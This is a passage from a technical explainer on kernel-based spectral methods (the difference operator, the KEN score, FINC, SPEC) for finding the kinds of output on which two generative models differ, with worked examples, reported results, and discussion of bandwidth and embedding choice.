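where η is the factor by which a mode must be more frequent in the test model before it counts as a difference. Zhang and colleagues take η ≥ 1. Their early version calls Λ a "conditional" covariance matrix, but it does not condition on prompts.

In the running example with η = 1, Λ is diagonal, with eigenvalues of 0 for dogs, 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for birds. The eigenvector for 0.1 identifies cats, which the test model overproduces, and the one for −0.1 identifies birds, which it underproduces. Both models produce dogs equally often. With η = 1.2 the eigenvalues become −0.1, 0.06 and −0.16, so the one for cats is still positive. It falls to zero at η = 1.5, the ratio of the test model's cat frequency to the reference model's. As η grows without limit, only modes that the reference model never produces keep positive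 eigenvalues.

A second theorem extends the first to two models. Let γᵢ be the frequency of mode i in the reference model. If both models have tight, well-separated modes and the matching modes have nearly the same centres, the positive eigenvalues of Λ are close to

max(ωᵢ − ηγᵢ, 0).

The error bound again has a term for spread and a term for overlap. The spread term now also grows with the distance between the centres of matching test and reference modes, so a kind of output that both models produce equally often, but in slightly different styles, raises the bound. Because the reference model's share of this term is multiplied by η², the bound is much looser at η = 10 than at η = 1.

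### Two single outputs

The smallest case shows what a difference in style does. Suppose the test model always produces x and the reference model always produces y, and write k for k(x, y). With η = 1, the operator is φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ − φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ. It acts only on the plane that contains the two feature vectors. In coordinates where φ(x) = (1, 0) and φ(y) = (k, √(1 − k²)), its trace is 0 and its determinant is −(1 − k²), so its eigenvalues are

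λ = ±√(1 − k²).

The eigenvalues are ±1 at k = 0 and shrink slowly to 0 at k = 1. At k = 0.95 they are still ±0.31.

More generally, let x have weight p in the test operator and let y have weight q in ηC_Q. The same calculation gives

λ = ½[(p − q) ± √((p + q)² − 4pqk²)].

Suppose 10% of each model's outputs show a smiling child, but the two models render the skin differently and k = 0.95. The frequencies are equal, so the mode should not count as a difference for any η ≥ 1. Yet the positive eigenvalue is 0.031 at η = 1 and 0.011 at η = 10. It never falls below p(1 − k²), about 0.010, however large η is. At η = 10, a small style difference within a common kind of output can produce as large an eigenvalue as a kind that makes up 1% of the test model's outputs and is absent from the reference model's.

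When both models produce the same two kinds of output, similarity between the kinds instead hides a difference in frequency. In the earlier example of tabby and ginger cats, each colour's frequency differs by 0.2 between the models, so the difference operator is 0.2 times the two-point operator. With a kernel value of 0.95 between the colours, its eigenvalues are only ±0.062. An eigenvalue equals an excess in frequency only when the kernel separates the kinds almost completely.

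### Computing the eigenvectors from samples

As with a single model's operator, kernel values between samples suffice to find the eigenvalues of Λ. Stack the scaled feature vectors of all samples into one matrix A. Its first n rows are φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/√n and its last m rows are √η·φ(yⱼ)ᵀ/√m. Let D be the diagonal matrix with n entries of +1 followed by m entries of −1. The estimate of the difference operator is then

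Λ̂ = AᵀDA.

By the argument that linked Ĉ to K/n, its nonzero eigenvalues are those of DAAᵀ, which is the block matrix

```
          K_XX          √η·K_XY
DAAᵀ =
        −√η·K_XYᵀ        −η·K_YY
```

Here K_XX contains the kernel values between points in the test sample, divided by n. K_YY contains the values between points in the reference sample, divided by m, and K_XY contains the values between test and reference points, divided by √(nm).

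The top right block has a plus sign and the bottom left block a minus sign, so this matrix is not symmetric, and the fast, stable routines for symmetric matrices do not apply to it. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem with a Cholesky decomposition, which writes a positive semidefinite matrix as VᵀV with V upper triangular. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the matrix AAᵀ, which has the same blocks as above but with plus signs throughout.
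2. Decompose it as VᵀV.
3. Form the symmetric matrix VDVᵀ, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of Λ̂.
4. For each large positive eigenvalue λ, take the eigenvector u of VDVᵀ and compute v = DVᵀu.
5. If the first n entries of v have a negative sum, reverse the sign of v.
6. Display the test outputs with the largest entries in v.

For one output from each model with k = 0.6 and η = 1, the first three steps give

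```
        1    0.6           1   0.6             0.64  −0.48
AAᵀ =              V =                VDVᵀ =
       0.6    1            0   0.8            −0.48  −0.64
```

The last matrix has eigenvalues ±0.8, in agreement with √(1 − 0.36).

The entries of v can rank samples because each is proportional to the inner product of a sample's feature vector with w = Aᵀv, an eigenvector of Λ̂ in feature space. The entry for a test output xᵢ is ⟨φ(xᵢ), w⟩/(λ√n), so a large entry means the output lies far along w. The sign is reversed for reference outputs.

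The published algorithm returns u, so step 4 is easy to miss. Suppose the test sample consists of two almost identical pictures of a cat and the reference sample contains nothing similar. The eigenvector u then has nearly all its weight on the first entry and would select only one picture. Multiplying u by DVᵀ gives both pictures the same weight.

The number of positive eigenvalues does not show whether the models differ. With a Gaussian kernel and no duplicate embedding vectors, V is invertible, so by Sylvester's law of inertia VDVᵀ has exactly n positive and m negative eigenvalues for every η, even if both samples come from the same model. Only the size of an eigenvalue can suggest a difference, and chance can produce a sizeable one. The two runs of ten images considered earlier both came from the test model, but their difference operator has eigenvalues 0.1, 0 and −0.1, the same as for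 the two models that differ.

The decomposition takes on the order of (n + m)³ steps, or 10¹² for the 5,000 test and 5,000 reference images that Zhang and colleagues use. A follow-up paper, *Identification of Novel Modes in Generative Models via Fourier-based Differential Clustering* (2024), uses random Fourier features to reduce the number of steps.

### The KEN score

Zhang and colleagues summarise the positive eigenvalues in a single number, the kernel-based entropic novelty (KEN) score. With S for the sum of the positive eigenvalues,

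KEN = Σᵢ λᵢ log(S/λᵢ), summed over the positive eigenvalues.

The score is S times the entropy of the proportions λᵢ/S, so it increases with the total excess and with the number of modes that share it.

With η = 1 and ideal eigenvalues, KEN is also a conditional entropy. It is the average uncertainty that remains for an adversary who knows the reference sample and has to guess the mode of a random test output. The adversary learns the mode if the output matches one in the reference sample, and otherwise learns nothing.

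The paper tests the score on two-dimensional Gaussian mixtures with σ = 0.5 and η = 1. The reference distribution usually has four equally frequent modes, centred at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The new modes in the test distribution are centred at (±0.7, ±0.7). The table compares the reported scores with the formula's values for ideal eigenvalues, using natural logarithms. The reverse score swaps the two distributions.

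| Test distribution | KEN, ideal | KEN, reported | Reverse, ideal | Reverse, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two new modes at 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Four new modes at 1/4 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Four new and two shared modes at 1/6 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Four new modes at 0.05, two shared at 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Same as the reference | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |

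In the third row, for example, each shared mode has frequency 1/6 in the test distribution and 1/4 in the reference, so neither produces a positive eigenvalue. The four new modes each produce an eigenvalue of 1/6. These eigenvalues sum to 2/3, and KEN is (2/3)·log 4 = 0.92.

The close match is partly luck. Neighbouring test and reference centres are only 0.76 apart, about 1.5σ, which gives a kernel value of 0.31. If the four new modes in the second row were single points, this overlap would lower their eigenvalues from 0.25 to between 0.21 and 0.24, and KEN would be 1.24. The spread of samples within each mode adds small eigenvalues, which raise KEN again. The overlap term of the second theorem allows a total squared error of about 1.6 here, but the overlap causes an error of only about 0.003. The method can therefore work well even when the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

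In another setting, the reference distribution has eight modes, each with weight 1/8, and the test distribution has four, each with weight 1/4. KEN is 1.39, almost the same as with four reference modes, but the reverse score rises from 1.40 to 1.83. Eight separate modes with no counterpart in the test distribution would give a reverse score of log 8 = 2.08, so crowding probably lowers it.

### Results on images

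For a comparison of real generators, Zhang and colleagues took five models trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. InsGen, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL are GANs, LDM is a diffusion model and VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which decodes images from random codes. They drew 5,000 images per model, embedded them with Inception and computed KEN for every ordered pair:

| Reference model | InsGen | StyleGAN-XL | StyleGAN2 | LDM | VDVAE |
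|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsGen | – | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1.17 | – | 1.18 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| StyleGAN2 | 1.18 | 1.19 | – | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| LDM | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.26 | – | 0.91 |
| VDVAE | 1.87 | 1.83 | 1.76 | 1.59 | – |
| Average | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The columns are the test models, in descending order of average score. VDVAE has the lowest scores as a test model, and the other models score highest against it, which suggests that it produces fewer kinds of faces. Since S is at most 1, InsGen's score of 1.87 against VDVAE means that its excess over VDVAE spreads over at least e^1.87 ≈ 6.5 effective directions.

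InsGen has the highest average, but it leads StyleGAN-XL by only 0.01, and the table gives no margin of error. The table also has no score for two samples from the same model. Sampling noise would make that score positive, so the table doesn't show how much of a score such as 1.17 reflects a real difference.

The top eigenvector for InsGen against LDM selected people wearing sunglasses, and the one for StyleGAN2 against VDVAE selected children. The method also identified wild animals when comparing two collections of real images, AFHQ and the dog images of ImageNet, of which only AFHQ contains wild animals. The researchers named these groups by looking at the highest-ranked images. They searched the reference collections for similar images and found none, but did not count how often each kind occurred in the generators' outputs.

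They also looked for kinds of faces that LDM fails to produce. They made LDM the reference and set η = 10, so that a kind making up 2% of the test images would count only if it made up less than 0.2% of LDM's, or fewer than ten images in 5,000. The search returned people with microphones, with round hats and with black uniform hats. The groups were similar when the test sample came from the training photographs or the other generators, so they are probably not due to a peculiarity of one test sample. However, a peculiarity in how LDM renders images would affect every comparison, and at η = 10 it can produce eigenvalues as large as those of a rare missing kind. Counting hats and microphones in LDM's outputs would show whether these kinds are actually missing.

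Another experiment tested whether KEN measures novelty rather than diversity. The reference contained five classes of land animals from ImageNet. The test distribution replaced a fraction α of these land animals with one to three classes of aquatic animals, and so became less diverse as α rose. As α rose, three measures of diversity or coverage, including RKE, fell, while KEN rose. Two older scores that rate the novelty of individual samples also rose, but unlike KEN, they barely changed when the number of aquatic classes went from one to three.

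The rise with α follows directly from the definition when η = 1. With C_N for the operator of the aquatic images, the difference operator is

αC_N + (1 − α)C_Q − C_Q = α(C_N − C_Q),

so every eigenvalue, and therefore KEN, is proportional to α. The response to the number of classes is better evidence that the score counts modes. But the result for a single aquatic class is surprising at first, because one tight new mode would give a KEN score of zero.

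### Where the score and the eigenvectors mislead

If exactly one mode is in excess, its eigenvalue equals S and KEN is λ log 1 = 0, whatever the mode's weight. KEN is therefore zero in both directions in the example of dogs, cats and birds. It is also zero if the test model produces only cats and the reference model only dogs, even though the two models share no modes. An investigator who wants to know the size of the excess should report S or the eigenvalues.

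The single aquatic class scored above zero because its photographs vary in pose, background and colour, and a mode with such spread has many eigenvalues. KEN therefore counts variety within a mode as if it were several modes. For a one-dimensional Gaussian mode whose standard deviation equals the bandwidth, the eigenvalues are 0.618, 0.236, 0.090 and so on, each 0.382 times the one before. If the mode varies by that much in ten independent directions, its largest eigenvalue is 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.008 of the mode's weight. A diffuse new mode that accounts for 40% of the test model's outputs then has a top eigenvalue of 0.003, while a set of near-duplicates that accounts for 2% has one of 0.02. Sorting by eigenvalue therefore favours outputs that closely resemble one another.

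Equal eigenvalues cause another problem. Suppose the test model produces 10% cats and 10% foxes, and the reference model neither. If the kernel value between a cat and a fox is 0, both directions have eigenvalue 0.1. Any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane is then an equally valid pair of eigenvectors, and the software may return one that mixes the two animals. The slightest similarity makes the mixing certain: with a kernel value of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.11 and 0.09, and their eigenvectors are proportional to

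φ(cat) + φ(fox) and φ(cat) − φ(fox).

The first eigenvector ranks cats and foxes equally, as the witness function does. The second eigenvector gives cats positive entries and foxes negative ones, so one has to look at both ends of the ranking to see the two groups. If the excesses are 12% and 8% instead, a cat lies about 3.5 times as far along the first eigenvector as a fox, and the highest-ranked images are again all cats. Eigenvectors separate modes reliably only if the gaps between their eigenvalues are large compared with the similarity between modes and the sampling noise. The Gaussian mixtures with equal frequencies do not test this, because KEN depends only on the eigenvalues.

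### What second-order features can detect

Covariance operators contain only averages of products of two features, so comparing them might miss some differences between the distributions, such as a difference in means or in the shape of the tails. When η = 1, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm of the difference operator is an MMD, which lets us check exactly whether this happens.

For two outputs x and y, the inner product of their operators is

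⟨φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ⟩ = Tr(φ(x)φ(x)ᵀφ(y)φ(y)ᵀ) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩² = k(x, y)².

Since C_P and C_Q are averages of such operators, the squared norm multiplies out in the same way as squared MMD:

‖C_P − C_Q‖² = E[k(X, X′)²] + E[k(Y, Y′)²] − 2E[k(X, Y)²].

The right side is the squared MMD with k² as the kernel. The squared norm is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the running example, this sum is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. It equals the squared MMD found earlier because k takes only the values 0 and 1, so k² = k. For two single outputs, both sides are 2(1 − k²).

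Whether the suspicion is justified therefore depends on whether k² is characteristic. The square of a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ/√2, which is characteristic, so the exact operators differ whenever the distributions of embedding vectors differ. The features are nonlinear functions of the embedding, and averages of their products retain information about moments of every order. The suspicion is justified when the kernel is the plain inner product ⟨x, y⟩, because C_P then contains only the second moments of the embedding vectors. In that case k² is the squared inner product, which has the same value for x and −x, as in the earlier example.

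The identity also means that, as an overall measure of whether two models differ, the norm of the difference operator does no more than an MMD with a narrower bandwidth. For the tabby and ginger cats, squared MMD rises from 0.004 to 0.0078, about the same gain as from dividing the bandwidth by √2. The operator's advantage is that it splits this total into directions, each with its own list of outputs. Looking at only a few eigenvectors, or reducing the positive eigenvalues to KEN, can still lose information.

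### Related ways to compare two covariances

Subtracting covariances predates its use on generative models. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) subtracts the mean from both a target and a background dataset, then finds the top eigenvectors of C_X − αC_Y. These are directions in which the target varies a lot and the background varies little. The formula is the difference operator with α in place of η, but it uses covariances of the centred data vectors, with no feature map. Centring removes differences that matter when comparing models. If one model always outputs the same cat and the other the same bird, both centred covariances are zero, and so is their difference.

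The two parameters have similar effects at their extremes. According to *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021), contrastive PCA reduces to ordinary PCA of the target when its parameter is zero. When the parameter is very large, it amounts to PCA of the target restricted to directions in which the background does not vary. A finite reference sample always leaves such directions in a Gaussian kernel's feature space, so the positive eigenvalues of Λ̂ never vanish, however large η is.

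Choosing α has been persistently difficult, and *DPCA* (2017) notes that no rule of thumb exists. The original algorithm tries a list of values, uses the angles between the resulting subspaces to measure their similarity, and presents a few of the values to the user. *An online algorithm for contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2022) finds that the results are sensitive to α. In its signal-plus-noise model, equal weights on the two covariances should be best, but weighting the background more heavily often works better in practice. The difference operator's η is easier to choose because it can be read directly as a ratio of frequencies, but this reading requires tight, well-separated modes, which the theorems also assume.

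Generalised eigenvalue methods avoid the parameter η by solving C_P v = ρC_Q v, which ranks directions by the ratio of the two models' values instead of the difference. In the running example, ρ is 1.5 for cats, 1 for dogs and 0.67 for birds. Λ has a positive eigenvalue exactly when some direction has a ratio above η, but the two approaches can rank modes in a different order. A kind of output with a frequency of 0.1% in P and 0.01% in Q has a ratio of 10 and ranks above cats, although its excess is only 0.0009, compared with 0.1 for cats. The ratio is therefore better suited to finding rare outputs that are nearly absent from the reference model. It is also more sensitive to noise, because it divides by small estimated values, and with a Gaussian kernel it stays finite only if a constant γ is added to the eigenvalues of C_Q.

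Bach compares the two operators through their relative entropy,

D(C_P ‖ C_Q) = Tr(C_P(log C_P − log C_Q)),

and shows that it shares many properties with the ordinary relative entropy between distributions. When the features of different kinds are orthonormal, the two are equal. For the running example the value is 0.3·log(1.5) + 0.2·log(0.67) = 0.041, which is positive even though KEN is zero. But the relative entropy is infinite whenever the test operator has weight in a direction that the reference operator lacks. For two single outputs this happens at every k below 1, even for nearly identical images, whereas the eigenvalues ±√(1 − k²) shrink towards zero as the images become alike. An estimate from samples therefore needs regularisation, as the generalised eigenvalues do. The Jensen–Shannon version compares each operator with the average of the two and stays finite; in the example it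 is 0.010. Both versions measure how far apart the models are, and neither identifies the outputs responsible.

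## Large samples, and the choice of kernel and embedding model

A spectral comparison can find a kind of output only if the samples contain enough examples of it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of 10,000 images holds about ten per class. When *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* grouped 10,000 ImageNet images by their leading eigenvectors, one group contained both elephants and foxes. The groups became more coherent as the sample grew to 250,000.

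The exact method cannot handle samples of that size. It decomposes a matrix with n + m rows, so ten times as many outputs take about 1,000 times as many steps. With 100,000 outputs from each model, the kernel matrix also has 4 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take up 320 GB of memory in double precision. The usual remedy is to replace the Gaussian kernel's infinitely many features with a few thousand random ones.

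### From a kernel to cosines and sines

A kernel is shift-invariant if its value depends only on the difference x − y. The Gaussian kernel is one example. Another is cos(ω·(x − y)) for any fixed vector ω, because

cos(ω·(x − y)) = cos(ω·x) cos(ω·y) + sin(ω·x) sin(ω·y),

which is the inner product of the two-dimensional feature vectors (cos ω·x, sin ω·x) and (cos ω·y, sin ω·y). Averaging such kernels over different vectors ω gives another shift-invariant kernel. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous, real-valued shift-invariant kernel with k(x, x) = 1 is an average of this form, and the Fourier transform of the kernel gives the probability distribution of ω. For the Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ, this distribution is itself Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 1/σ² in every coordinate:

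exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)) = E[cos(ω·(x − y))].

Rahimi and Recht proposed in 2007 to replace the expectation with an average over r randomly drawn vectors ω₁, …, ωᵣ. This gives an explicit feature map with 2r coordinates, called random Fourier features:

φ̃(x) = (1/√r)·(cos ω₁·x, sin ω₁·x, …, cos ωᵣ·x, sin ωᵣ·x).

Each cosine and sine pair contributes 1/r to the squared length, so φ̃(x) always has length 1, as with the exact kernel.

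For two points on a line at distance 1 and σ = 1, the exact kernel value is 0.61. If the draws are ω = 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the approximation is the average of their cosines, (0.88 + 0.36 + 0.96)/3 = 0.73. The standard deviation of the error is (1 − k²)/√(2r), where k is the exact value and r is the number of draws. With r = 2,000, it is about 0.01 for these two points and at most 0.016 for any pair.

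### FINC

Zhang, Jalali and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Differences in Generative Models*, apply these features to the difference operator. They call their method Fourier-based Identification of Novel Clusters (FINC). It works as follows:

1. Draw r vectors ω from the Gaussian distribution with variance 1/σ² in each coordinate.
2. Compute φ̃(x) for every test output and average the 2r × 2r matrices φ̃(x)φ̃(x)ᵀ to obtain C̃_P.
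3. Do the same for the reference outputs, with the same vectors ω, to obtain C̃_Q.
4. Compute C̃_P − ηC̃_Q and find its eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues.
5. For each such eigenvector u, score every output by the inner product ⟨u, φ̃(x)⟩ and display the outputs with the highest scores.

The matrix in step 4 is symmetric, so FINC does not need the exact method's Cholesky decomposition, but it still needs the same correction to the sign of u. The printed algorithm initialises r × r matrices, but they should be 2r × 2r because the feature map has 2r coordinates.

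The program can process the outputs in batches and discard each batch after adding it to the average. Computing the averages takes about (n + m)(2r)² steps, and computing the eigenvectors takes about (2r)³. For 50,000 outputs per model and r = 2,000, the total is about 1.7 × 10¹² steps, compared with 10¹⁵ for the exact method.

FINC can also score outputs that were in neither sample, using only the r vectors ω and the eigenvector. The exact method can score new outputs too, but each score requires a kernel value between the new output and each of the n + m samples. In a check with eight unseen images and two modes for each of two pairs of datasets, images that looked more like a mode generally received higher scores for it.

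Zhang and colleagues timed the method on ImageNet. The table gives the times in seconds, and a dash means that the method ran out of memory. The exact method here is the faster version, which uses the Cholesky decomposition.

| Outputs per model | Exact, CPU | FINC, CPU | Exact, GPU | FINC, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 61.7 | 62.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 266 | 126 | 16.7 | 3.1 |
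| 25,000 | 2,045 | 311 | – | 7.6 |
| 50,000 | 10,934 | 618 | – | 15.0 |
| 100,000 | – | 1,248 | – | 29.8 |
| 250,000 | – | 3,090 | – | 74.3 |

Below about 5,000 outputs per model, the exact method is at least as fast as the approximation on a CPU, so there is no reason to approximate. Without the Cholesky decomposition, the exact method took four hours for 25,000 outputs per model and did not finish 50,000 within a day. Two other baselines, which score each output for novelty and then cluster the novel ones, ran out of memory at the same sample sizes as the exact method.

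### How many random features are enough

The approximation theorem for FINC states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the eigenvalues λ̃ᵢ from the random features and the exact eigenvalues λᵢ satisfy

√(Σᵢ (λ̃ᵢ − λᵢ)²) ≤ (2(1 + η))^(3/2) · (log((n + m)/δ)/r)^(1/4).

The bound depends on the sample size only through a logarithm, so the number of features hardly needs to grow with the sample. But the bound is too weak to justify any practical choice of r. For η = 1, 50,000 outputs per model, r = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 2.3, while no eigenvalue can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 600 million random vectors. The fourth root arises because the proof takes square roots of the kernel matrices, which can greatly magnify small errors. The proof uses square roots because the exact method's matrix is not symmetric.

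For a single model, the standard deviation given earlier leads to a more useful estimate of the eigenvalue error. Averaged over all pairs of outputs, the squared error in the kernel values is at most 1/(2r). By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the total eigenvalue error is typically at most 1/√(2r), which is 0.016 for r = 2,000 at any sample size. This is small compared with a mode that makes up 10% of the outputs, but may not be small compared with one ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1%. However, the error is spread over thousands of eigenvalues.

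Zhang and colleagues tried r = 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 and report that 2,000 kept their estimate of the approximation error below 1% throughout. Other data may need a larger r. When a related method, described below, was applied to about 120,000 varied photographs from the MS-COCO collection, the groups of images were still inconsistent at r = 3,000 and became clean only at 6,000.

*Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* uses the same features to compute the Vendi and RKE diversity scores of a single model, and calls the method Fourier-based Kernel Entropy Approximation (FKEA). It proves that computing any score in the Vendi family exactly, except RKE, is at least as hard as multiplying two n × n matrices, so only an approximation can run in time that grows linearly with n. On ImageNet, computing the exact Vendi score took 5,488 seconds for 30,000 images and ran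 out of memory at 40,000. FKEA with 8,000 features took 267 seconds for 250,000 images.

Computing the diversity scores takes more features than searching for the leading modes does. An operator on 2r features has at most 2r nonzero eigenvalues, so the effective number of modes cannot exceed 2r. The Vendi score for 100,000 ImageNet images was 9,177 with 16,000 features, but it could not have exceeded 4,000 with the 4,000 features that FINC uses.

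### What FINC found

Zhang and colleagues first tested FINC on a known difference. They split handwritten digits into two halves and coloured 50% of the images in the test half, with a different colour for each digit. The ten leading modes were the ten coloured digits. This is an easy case because the comparison used raw pixels, in which the colours are far apart.

For real generators, the researchers drew at least 50,000 images from each of several models trained on ImageNet and embedded them with DINOv2. Koalas were among the kinds of image that the diffusion model LDM produced more often than other generators did. For images that GigaGAN made from MS-COCO captions, the method flagged bathrooms and seascapes as over-represented, and zebras, giraffes and trains as under-represented. As with the exact method, the researchers named the groups by eye and did not count the koalas or zebras in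 each sample.

In a comparison with FINC on ImageNet, some of the exact method's groups mixed several kinds of image, but the exact method had only 10,000 images per model, while FINC had 50,000. On the smaller AFHQ collection of animal faces, the two methods found nearly identical modes. FINC's advantage on ImageNet therefore probably comes from the larger sample, which only FINC could process.

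The two samples can come from the same model. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a CLIP-based score to compare the 20% of a text-to-image model's images that best matched their prompts with the 20% that matched worst. Across three models, zebras, cats and dogs were typical of the best matches, while buses and electronic devices were typical of the worst.

### The bandwidth decides what counts as one mode

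In a small example, the test model generates three cats and one dog, and the reference model generates one cat and three dogs. Any two different images of the same animal are at distance 1 in the embedding space, and every cat is at distance 10 from every dog. If the modes are tight and well separated, the test model's eigenvalues should be close to 0.75 and 0.25, and the difference operator with η = 1 should have one large positive eigenvalue of 0.5, for cats. The table shows the results at three bandwidths.

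| σ | Kernel value, same animal | Kernel value, cat and dog | Eigenvalues, test model | Positive eigenvalues, difference operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.0003 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.50, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 0.99, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0, 0, 0 |

At σ = 0.3, every image is its own mode. The difference operator would have the same eigenvalues if both samples came from one model, so we can't use them to tell whether the models differ. At σ = 50, cats and dogs merge into a single mode with eigenvalue 0.99. The eigenvalue for the difference between the models has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1, and its eigenvector hardly separates the animals, with projections of 0.77 for a cat and 0.63 for a dog.

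Real embeddings have structure on many scales, so there is often no single correct bandwidth between the extremes. Zhang and colleagues ran FINC with σ = 5, 15 and 25. Smaller values gave narrow modes of very similar images, and larger values gave broader, more varied ones. A single bandwidth can also produce modes of different breadth. For example, the FKEA paper analysed GPT-3.5 paragraphs about 100 countries, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and σ = 0.9. The 100 top-scoring paragraphs for the first eigenvector covered five African countries, including Burkina Faso (34%) and Benin (23%), while the top 100 for the third eigenvector were all about Azerbaijan.

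The papers choose σ in several ways. One choice is the median distance between samples, which adapts to the scale of the embedding but not to the size of its clusters. The CLIP-based score CMMD fixes σ at 10. If the CLIP vectors have length 1, no two of them are more than 2 apart, so every kernel value is at least 0.98, as in the bottom row of the table. FKEA tunes σ separately for each dataset and embedding. For DINOv2 it uses 25 on ImageNet, 22 on MS-COCO and 20 on faces, and for SwAV, another image embedding, it uses 0.8 on ImageNet. A value of σ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the embedding model.

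Zhang and colleagues search for the smallest σ that keeps a variance below 0.01, but they do not define which variance. They presumably want the finest resolution at which the results are still stable from sample to sample. Taken literally, the rule fails for very small σ, because all eigenvalues are then 1/n in every sample and do not vary. The threshold of 0.01 is also a convention, and because variance falls as samples grow, a larger sample may lead to a smaller σ and narrower modes.

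*The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* suggests learning the vectors ω that maximise the divergence between the two distributions. This makes the choice automatic, but the maximised divergence is partly due to chance differences between the samples, so one should learn the vectors on one part of the data and measure the divergence on another. None of these rules determines how fine the modes should be, but repeating the comparison at several bandwidths shows which findings depend on the bandwidth.

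### What the embedding model cannot see

A covariance operator cannot detect a difference that the embedding model has removed, whatever the bandwidth, sample size, number of features or value of η. If two outputs have similar but not identical vectors, the difference remains but is smaller, as it was for the tabby and ginger cats.

Such blind spots are partly intentional. Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* that developers typically train these networks to ignore small changes in texture or geometry that don't affect an image's content. Generators often leave such traces. Ristori and colleagues trained a separate pixel-based classifier for each generator to tell its images from real ones. The classifiers recognised their own generator's images well but often missed nearly all images from other generators,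 so each had evidently learned traces specific to one generator. An embedding that ignores these traces is an advantage when checking whether one model draws more cats, but a serious defect when looking for rendering faults.

The best evidence that the choice of embedding model changes how generators are ranked comes from scores of image quality. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgements from over 1,000 people of whether single images were real or generated. The images came from 41 generators trained on four datasets. On three of the datasets, people found images from diffusion models the hardest to recognise as generated. On the fourth, which consists of faces, they found them about as hard to recognise as images from GANs. But the Fréchet distance on Inception features tended to rank GANs higher. Replacing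 Inception with DINOv2 largely removed the disagreement. Replacing the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance on the same features hardly changed the ranking, so the embedding mattered more than the statistic.

Stein and colleagues also mapped which parts of an image influence the Fréchet distance. With Inception, the most influential regions of a portrait were mostly outside the face. With CLIP, the influential regions were concentrated on a few main objects or facial features, while with DINOv2 they usually covered the whole structure of the image.

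Ristori and colleagues later used the same four datasets to measure how kernel distances between generated and real images correlate with how often people confuse the two. A good distance should have a correlation near −1, since people make fewer mistakes when generated images differ more from real ones.

| Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | LSUN Bedroom | FFHQ faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance, Inception | −0.95 | 0.47 | −0.02 | −0.60 |
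| Kernel distance, DINOv2 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.92 | −0.47 |
| CMMD, CLIP | −0.96 | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

On ImageNet, Inception's correlation has the wrong sign. On faces, Inception appears to do best, but with only nine generators a correlation must be beyond about ±0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results on faces do not show which embedding is better. All these figures concern realism, so they do not establish which embedding is best at finding the kinds of content on which two models differ.

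DINOv2 is not always the better choice. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) used the Fréchet distance to select a generator setting, then trained a medical classifier on the resulting images. Inception and DINOv2 embeddings led to different settings. One classifier architecture scored 0.511 with the Inception choice, compared with 0.485 for DINOv2 and 0.475 for random selection. With another architecture, the scores for the Inception and DINOv2 choices were too close to separate. This is in effect a comparison of two generator settings, so it is weak evidence about medical images in general.

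An embedding can also be too closely related to the generator to evaluate it independently. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tested a new sampling method in nine settings. The method had the best Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features in all nine and the best CMMD, which uses CLIP embeddings, in eight. In the remaining setting, the generator worked in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent measure there.

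Different versions of the same embedding model can give different Fréchet distances. *GPIC* (2026) compared five generators using eight variants of DINOv2. The distances changed, but the rankings largely agreed, with a concordance of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement. Modes can be similarly stable. When Zhang and colleagues analysed GigaGAN's images with other embedding models, the two leading modes stayed the same and the third changed.

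### Comparing two embedding models with SPEC

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, use a spectral difference to find out what one embedding model groups together and another does not. Their method, Spectral Pairwise Embedding Comparison (SPEC), takes one set of n items and computes a kernel matrix with each embedding model, K₁ and K₂. Both matrices have the same items in their rows and columns, so one can subtract them directly, even if the embedding vectors have different lengths:

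Λ = (K₁ − K₂)/n.

An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue indicates items that the first model groups more strongly than the second. Negative eigenvalues indicate the reverse.

Take a black cat, a white cat, a black dog and a white dog. Suppose that the first model gives a kernel value of 1 to images of the same animal and 0 otherwise, while the second gives 1 to images of the same colour and 0 otherwise. In that order of the images,

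```
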